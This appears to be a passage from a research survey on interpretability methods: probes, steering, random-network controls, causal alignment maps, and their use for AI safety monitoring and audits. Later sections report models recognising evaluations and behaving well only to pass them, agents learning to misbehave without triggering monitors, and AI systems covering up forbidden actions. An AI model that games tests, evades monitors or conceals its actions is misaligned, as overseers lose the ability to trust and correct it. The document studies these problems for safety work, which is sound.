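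In this study, control also has a narrower meaning than steering. Removing the direction in Chameleon-7B harmed navigation, but adding a fixed amount of it to every token did not reliably restore performance. The model seems to rely on how the component along this direction varies from token to token, which adding a fixed amount can't reproduce.

### The same neurons as detectors and as steering vectors

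Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) avoids one difficulty in comparing detection with steering by using the same units for both. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open-weight models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The selection drew on the texts that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions and a readout of the neuron's output vector. Neither the detectors nor the steering vectors needed labelled examples or further training.

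The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They performed about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

Noise cancelling is one possible explanation for the difference. A trained classifier can combine thousands of activations and use the irrelevant ones to correct for noise in the others, which a few selected neurons can't do. This ability is of little use for steering. The model already adds each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, so later layers have had all of training to adapt to it. Shone and Dunlap did not test this explanation, but a comparison that varied the number of neurons could help test it. If noise cancelling is the reason, adding irrelevant but correlated neurons to the detector should close the gap with trained classifiers,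 while adding their output vectors to the steering vector should not help.

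## How both kinds of test can pass when there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they tested each spot in its brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity significantly predicted emotional situations. Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose someone tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for a correlation with some property and accepts any p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than one time in 20. About seven heads will pass even if none is related to the property. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a head would need a p-value below 0.05/144,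 or about 0.00035.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a simple probe did better than guessing. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis returns an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism. It argues that researchers should treat interpretations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty, and test them against stated alternatives. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations in this example, but it would not help in harder cases, where an effect is far above chance and also appears in a random network.

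### Probes that memorise

An accurate probe may have found a property in the activations, or it may have learned the task itself from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

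They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at a meaningless one, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe look up tags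 word by word.

Success on a control task may depend partly on the activations, in which case low selectivity isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other experiments had suggested that the probe was unusually selective.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis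 did better on the real labels, with an average gain in AUROC of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. Position alone therefore can't explain the probes' performance.

### What a random network already contains

A broader check is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. Suppose a probe on the trained network has accuracy T. The researcher makes B copies of the network, gives each one new random weights, trains a probe on each and counts the number k with an accuracy of at least T. The p-value is then

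p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each.

Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already predicted location fairly well (R² of about 0.45). Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was large and statistically significant,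 so the test does not reject every probing result.

Probes do well on random networks because different words still produce different activations. A probe can learn that the activation for "awful" tends to come from negative reviews, whatever the weights are. The activations do contain this information, but finding it doesn't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment. For someone who only wants a forecast, the right baseline is instead the best forecast that doesn't use the network's internals, such as the one from hyperparameters in the parentheses experiment.

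The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which have no labels to memorise. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether its features are easy to describe. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to decide whether the tokens marked in other texts activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from this test across Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights.

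In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When the team replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore measure real structure, but a random network has enough of it to score well. Its features usually respond to one token or a few, and a description such as "fires on the word 'serendipitous'" can be correct. As in the house-price example, this structure comes from the data, not from anything the network has learned.

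The result has limits. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored clearly higher. Heap and colleagues also found that features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers of trained models, but not in random ones, so a measure of how many tokens activate a feature can separate the two. They accept that some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or correspond to a single token, so features for it don't appear without training.

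### A map that supplies the answers

Interventions were meant to solve this problem, since they test what the network does with its activations. But a researcher who tests an algorithm by interchange interventions also needs a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the activations. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, which the definition of causal abstraction allows. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, provided that:

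- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

These are fairly mild conditions. The team proved, for instance, that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely meet the one about different inputs.

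A layer with two units and three inputs can illustrate the proof. Suppose the map gives the inputs' activations the codes (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), where the first number stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is spare. Either number identifies the input, so the first determines the variable's value. Putting the variable from input 3 into input 1 gives (3, 1), a code that belongs to no input. The map has to turn this code back into an activation so that the run can continue, and we can define it to use any activation not already in use. If the algorithm's output for this combination is True, we can pick an activation that makes the network output True. We can do the same for every other combination, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 because we built the map to make every exchange match the algorithm. Even with infinitely many inputs there are enough unused activations,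 because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task, which the two smallest never learn. With a reversible neural network as the map, they found near-perfect alignments for all four models before the models had any training. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, though less accurately. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, whereas the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task.

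A model can match an algorithm in every exchange and still fail the task, because the map helps determine the altered activation produced by an exchange between two different prompts but has no influence on an ordinary run. Anyone who used the algorithm to predict the unedited model's answers would see the failure at once.

In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the team tested with different names, the complex map no longer worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well. So the complex map's success on random weights seems to have depended on memorising names.

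Learned maps don't fit every algorithm, either. In a task like the earlier one with two pairs of shapes, one proposed algorithm stores the first item and does the rest in one step. No map got this algorithm's IIA much above 50% on held-out exchanges, although by the theorem a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold. With only 1,000 training exchanges, the complex map reached over 99% on those exchanges by memorising them. For algorithms that compare the pairs, complex maps succeeded at every layer, while linear maps did much worse at the third layer. A claim about where a network stores a variable therefore depends on which maps the researcher permits.

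Linear maps prevent most of these false positives, but they can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. Probing researchers had the same argument about large probes and never settled it.

### Several explanations for one network

A strict limit on the map still doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks so small that the researchers could test every candidate. One has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for each of the two mixed cases separately.

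The researchers found several sub-networks that each reproduced the whole network's answers without error, and more than one consistent account of what the neurons in a given sub-network compute. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and each had a perfect IIA of 1 in several different sets of neurons. The experiment shows that rival explanations can both score perfectly, but not how common such ties are in large models, where nobody can run such an exhaustive search.

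Statisticians would call the right explanation *unidentifiable* here. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adapts the definition to explanations of networks. The researcher specifies which questions an explanation has to answer and how often each is asked (μ), which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors (D). The expected error of an explanation e is

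L(e) = E_{q~μ} [ D(network's answer to q, answer implied by e) ]

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error. More data of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of each explanation's expected error, but it can't break a tie for the lowest.

The paper's example is a version of the OR gate. Units A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets all units outside it to zero. The table shows the network's output and each possible circuit's prediction. Editing a unit outside a circuit does not change that circuit's prediction.

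| | Input 1, no further edit | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, three circuits are correct. Preferring small circuits makes matters worse because it rules out the one with both units and leaves a tie between two incomplete ones. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn eliminates both incomplete circuits. When nobody has run such tests, the paper recommends that researchers report all the remaining explanations rather than pick one.

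Joshi and colleagues call such a set an *equivalence class*. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

Prediction and causal intervention can both leave several explanations tied, though usually for different reasons. Many probes can fit the same labelled activations equally well, and restricting the kind of probe reduces their number. In causal tests, ties more often arise because the network has redundant parts, any of which is enough for the behaviour. Researchers then need a greater variety of interventions.

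### Choosing interventions that break the tie

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) quantify the need for interventions in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Suppose two causal models fit all possible observations but disagree about 40% of interventions. Any set of predictions must then be wrong about at least 20% of interventions under one of the models, because if it were wrong about less than 20% under both, the models would disagree about less than 40%. Collecting more observations doesn't lower this bound.

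Their method starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. The researcher finds an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system and discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. The researcher repeats this until all the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention within a chosen resource limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, these predictions are correct, so the researcher can predict the results of interventions that nobody has run without knowing which remaining candidate is true.

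In one experiment, image classifiers learned from pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour went with digit size. After training on 60,000 examples, they made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based answer in 26% of cases, as often as colour-based answers would. This did not show up on the held-out pictures because colour and size went together in those too. The researchers needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify what each classifier was responding to.

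These edits intervene on the picture and leave the classifier unchanged. Because the classifier is only receiving unfamiliar pictures, a forecast of its answers would be a prediction about an unedited network. The distinction between intervention and prediction matters less when a researcher can create inputs that separate the possible causes.

The guarantee fails if every candidate is wrong. Some networks bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, and certificates for interventions on that unit could then be false without warning. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates.

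### Which errors each test catches

Prediction on fresh inputs and intervention on familiar ones fail in different places:

| Error | Predicting the unedited network on fresh inputs | Intervening on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature and the behaviour only share a cause | Misses it as long as the link holds | Catches it |
| The map supplies the algorithm's answers | Catches it if the network fails the task | Misses it |
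| An edit works through a pathway that is normally dormant | Catches it if the explanation then makes a wrong forecast | Misses it |
| The network works differently on unfamiliar inputs | Catches it if the fresh inputs are unfamiliar enough | Misses it |
| The circuit leaves out a redundant part | Misses it as long as the other part works | Catches it if the researcher forces each part separately |

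Leaving examples out of the training set isn't enough to make them a fresh test. An ordinary split of the data failed to expose the shortcuts in both the coloured digits and the repeated names. A researcher who suspects a shortcut should hold out whatever it depends on, such as a set of names or a combination of colour and size. Similarly, interventions used to choose a map or a circuit can't also test it, so the explanation should have to predict the results of other interventions.

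Random networks are a useful control for claims about what a model has learned, and they need no training. To check a causal claim, researchers can search for the same algorithm in a network with random weights, using the same kind of map. If that search also succeeds, success in the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The search is less likely to succeed in a random network when the map is simple, and reporting results for both simple and complex maps shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of map.

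Researchers also usually report IIA as a single number, although they estimate it from a sample of exchanges. If 90 out of 100 exchanges succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. Repeating the search for the map from a different random start, or using different prompts, may also change the result, so an interval that covers only the sampling of exchanges is too narrow. Even an interval that included these other sources of variation would describe only the uncertainty in the score, and a rival explanation may have the same score.

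## Which goal serves safety work?

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for researchers to agree on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers therefore propose judging interpretability work by whether it helps somebody solve a practical problem, as a third standard alongside causal faithfulness and predictive value.

### Usefulness as the standard

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) turns out well, and prefers those where its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal and give quick, objective feedback.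 Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal. They start with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only after these have failed.

Nanda and colleagues base part of their argument on their own experience. They spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. The team thinks it would have learned much faster from tasks with a clear outcome.

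They claim that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. They don't call ambitious reverse-engineering useless, and they can't rule out that it will succeed with more time. Critics reply that scientists can rarely tell in advance which discovery will matter, and that Newton could not have justified his work by its applications. Neither side can settle this by pointing to the past few years of interpretability, since the dispute is about work that would take longer to produce useful results.

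Under the pragmatic view, both prediction and intervention can serve safety work. A probe that catches harmful requests and a steering vector that prevents harmful answers both count as successes, even if nobody can explain why they work.

Joshi and colleagues accept usefulness as a goal but ask when success on a proxy task should carry over to the real one. Suppose a probe for deception does well on a test set in which a model plays characters who lie. The probe may be detecting deception, fiction, or the style of the prompts. Any of these would explain the score, but only the first gives a reason to expect the probe to catch an agent that conceals a failed test from its user. To tell them apart, researchers need to test the probe on honest statements in fiction and lies in ordinary reports. Joshi and colleagues add that knowing which explanations remain possible can make some later experiments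 unnecessary, because it shows in advance where a method may fail.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a researcher who asks whether success on a proxy task would be convincing is informally considering rival explanations, and a proxy task with realistic data rules some of them out. The objection matters most when nobody can measure whether the real goal has been met. Users will complain if a deception probe stops working on spam, but they may not notice if it stops working on a model that hides its intentions well.

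Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging the field by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to act differently than they otherwise would have, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate work on *concreteness* (how precisely it specifies the action) and *validation* (how much evidence there is that the action helps). The early circuit studies, such as the one on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, score low on both, although later work built on them. Some methods for editing facts in a model score high on both.

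According to Orgad and colleagues, researchers have little incentive to make their work actionable. Journals and conferences accept papers for new methods alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Access is also a problem, because most methods need a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for the powerful models that motivate much of the research.

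Their checklist asks researchers to beat standard alternatives such as prompting and finetuning, to show that the result holds across settings and random starts, and to check that the action doesn't damage other abilities. Requiring results across settings partly answers Joshi and colleagues' objection. The definition is also demanding, because showing that an insight improved a decision requires knowing how well people would have decided without it.

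### Prediction: monitors that read activations

Prediction has had its clearest practical use in monitoring, where a developer wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

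A probe that takes little compute is worth having as a first layer because it greatly reduces how much a slower reviewer has to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that a probe flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The probe raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the reviewer then keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 81 true and 100 false alarms remain, and the reviewer has read about 10,000 actions instead of a million. This assumes that the probe and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd phrasing misleads both, many more false alarms will reach people.

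A probe in this position doesn't have to detect a cause of the behaviour, but it does have to keep predicting the behaviour. Training can weaken that ability, because a model trained to avoid alarms may learn to misbehave without triggering them. OpenAI's account therefore covers how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful may get worse as AI develops.

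Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make such probes more robust. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in thousands of activations, including accidental ones. A probe that uses only a few features that people can interpret should be less likely to learn a shortcut. Two teams tested this in 2025.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder in four ways: few training examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed systematically from the training texts. Probes on sparse autoencoder features won on some individual datasets. But a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test results, so the team also chose the method for each dataset that scored best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options did not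 consistently improve the results.

The Google DeepMind team's *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, where it should have had the advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

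Having a meaning that people can recognise therefore didn't make these features robust. Causal role, which is a different property, did help somewhat in Huang and colleagues' tests of correctness prediction. Nanda and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unexpected things, for which nobody has labels to train a probe.

### Intervention: behaviour without signs of a test

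Some safety questions are about conditions that a developer can't observe. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved in 0% of cases. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The tests therefore no longer measured how it would behave when it didn't suspect it was being tested.

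Jack Lindsey and his team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represents awareness of being evaluated, subtracted it while the model ran, and repeated the measurement. The model now misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the work is one of the case studies that most influenced his view of the field.

A probe alone could not have produced this result. It might have shown that the model recognised nearly every test, but then there would have been almost no runs for comparison in which the model didn't suspect a test. Observation can't separate the effects of causes that always occur together, so the researchers intervened to make them occur separately.

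The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in normal use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, so the true rate on those tests could be higher. The direction may also contain something else, such as general caution, in which case the edit would make the model misbehave for another reason. Subtracting random directions of the same length helps to rule out general damage from the edit as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a direction that mixes awareness with caution. Misbehavior after the edit is more informative than good behavior, because it gives the developer specific transcripts to examine, while good behavior may mean only that the edit failed to remove the awareness.

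Researchers have also used interventions to trace the cause of a behaviour that developers had already noticed. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that harm-detection features and a refusal feature together reduced the attention that certain heads paid to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%.

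For safety, it matters whether a model that gives a wrong answer is deliberately withholding the right one. An accuracy of 48.1% is close to guessing, while a model that always chose the wrong letter on purpose would score near zero. The result therefore fits the explanation that the heads fail to pick up the answer. But a model that reversed about half of its answers could get the same score, so the average can't distinguish between the two explanations. Goel and colleagues present the study as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one question format.

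Auditors also read activations without changing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns an activation into a description in plain English. One copy of the model under study learns to write the description, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from it. The developers train both copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they became more informative as it went on.

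Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it in its output. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including changing the prompt. Agents with the tool also outperformed agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

### CHIVE: do activation readers help predict behaviour?

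Success in such investigations doesn't show how much the tool adds to what an auditor could learn from the transcript. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by testing how well explanations support counterfactual simulation, which means predicting the model's response to a changed prompt. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they were testing their own tool.

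They first needed many real behaviours with known answers. Their system CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) collects them in four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviours.
3. Have an agent investigate each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, the agent edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
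4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a Google Gemma model made a coding error, which the agent attributed to misleading names for the function's parameters. If this is right, renaming the parameters should make the error rarer, which the agent could test.

CHIVE has carried out thousands of investigations. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits, not the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The measurements also have some sampling error. If a behaviour's true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, two sets of 30 responses will typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance, and by 25 or more about one time in twenty. Large effects are therefore much easier to label reliably than small ones.

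For the main test, they gave another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit. The agent had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
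- a natural language autoencoder;
- a sparse autoencoder.

The team chose these tools because each had helped in earlier *auditing games*, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and others have to find it. In one game, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. After an open-ended investigation, each team had to explain the root cause of one of the 52 behaviours the model had learned from that objective.

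None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor. It also held after changes to the tools' settings and repeated manual and automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

The agents used the tools, and the output sometimes helped. For the coding error, the natural language autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer between "min" and "max", which helped the agent predict that the parameter names caused it. But in other cases the output left out the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled the gains.

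Karvonen and colleagues give a more general explanation. Each question is about whether some feature of the prompt drives a behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, but an agent could usually see both in the transcript. The outputs almost never stated the causal link between them, so the agent had to infer it from hints in text that was often thousands of tokens long.

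The team gives two reasons why the result may not carry over to the audits in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models). First, most behaviours in the study were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Auditors more often study behaviours like writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent a plan to do that more distinctly. Second, auditors also make claims about what a model believed, for example that it was legitimate to get round its permissions. Detecting such a belief can be useful even if nobody knows what it caused. Auditors can also concentrate on the few outputs that are unusually specific or surprising.

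Neither reason is fully reassuring. Tools that don't help with simple causes that anyone can check are less likely to help with causes that can't be checked. And a claim about belief often implies a causal one. For example, learning that a model considered its action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken an action it considered illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and, where possible, checking them by editing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to know how much the tools contributed.

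Joshi and colleagues' question about proxy tasks applies to this negative result. Anyone who can run a model can find out what a prompt edit does by trying it, so the study tests activation readers on the questions where they are least needed. It still provides the comparison that Orgad and colleagues' definition requires, and the tools made no difference.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

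The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each example paired one of the model's own transcripts with a claim that a certain edit would change what it had done, and the model had to answer yes or no.

They then tested the models on a situation absent from the training data. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model had to predict whether it would answer differently without the hint. Both models did substantially better than their untrained versions, and both also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some from a different source of transcripts. Earlier work had mostly trained models on the hint task itself and found only narrow generalisation, for instance from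 one wording of the hint to another. Training the models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results.

The method needs no access to activations once training is complete. The models may have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter for language models in general, so the improvement doesn't show that they can observe their own workings. Training a different model on the same transcripts would help distinguish these two explanations, because only the original model could benefit from access to its own internal states. The difference matters less to an auditor who just wants good forecasts.

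### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year it too had shifted away from seeking a complete explanation. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to concentrate on splitting networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

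One reason is that reading what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company has to investigate what happened and explain it to the public.

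The team's main tasks need different kinds of evidence. Monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words is a prediction task. According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because written reasoning is becoming less valuable.

**Root-cause analysis** needs causal claims. Lindsey describes these investigations as often depending on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances drove its decision. An investigator can approach the first question by reading activations, but the second requires an experiment that changes the circumstances, and the CHIVE results are a reason not to answer it from activation readings alone. Suppose an agent inserts a security flaw into monitoring code. Finding a representation of concealment would be a good reason to look further, but the agent may have been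 confused and represented concealment only because the task was about detecting it.

The team also wants to predict how training will shape the alignment of future models. In the parentheses experiment, forecasts for unseen training settings were useful but far from reliable. Knowing what a training method changes inside a model might improve these forecasts, so causal research could help with prediction here. The team's basic research on model cognition and generalisation could contribute to all of these tasks.

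The table lists common safety questions and the evidence needed to answer each one. The resource requirements assume access to the model's activations for any method that reads or changes them.

| Safety question | Evidence needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is an agent misbehaving now? | A signal that predicts misbehaviour on unfamiliar inputs, with a known rate of false alarms | Very little computing per action, but labelled examples and a review of the alarms |
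| Is this answer likely to be wrong? | A forecast of correctness that holds up under the expected shift | About one ordinary run for a probe, or 80 forward passes for counterfactual simulation with five tokens and 16 prompts |
| Which part of the prompt caused this behaviour? | Prompt edits with repeated sampling | 150 to 450 new responses for an investigation like CHIVE's |
| Would the model behave differently if it didn't suspect a test? | Suppression of the internal signal, with random directions as a control | A repeat of the whole evaluation for every direction and strength |
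| Did the model believe that its action was allowed? | A reading of the belief, plus an edit that changes the belief and little else | A cheap reading, but an edit that is often hard to design |
| How often will a rare disaster occur? | A probability estimate from a method that has worked on events with known rates | Thousands of runs or more, and far more to check the method |
| Does a fix work? | Fewer failures on new inputs, no serious side effects and a better result than prompting or finetuning | Full evaluations before and after the fix |
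| Will a new training method produce a misaligned model? | Forecasts that have succeeded on models trained in other new ways | Many training runs, which few developers can afford for large models |
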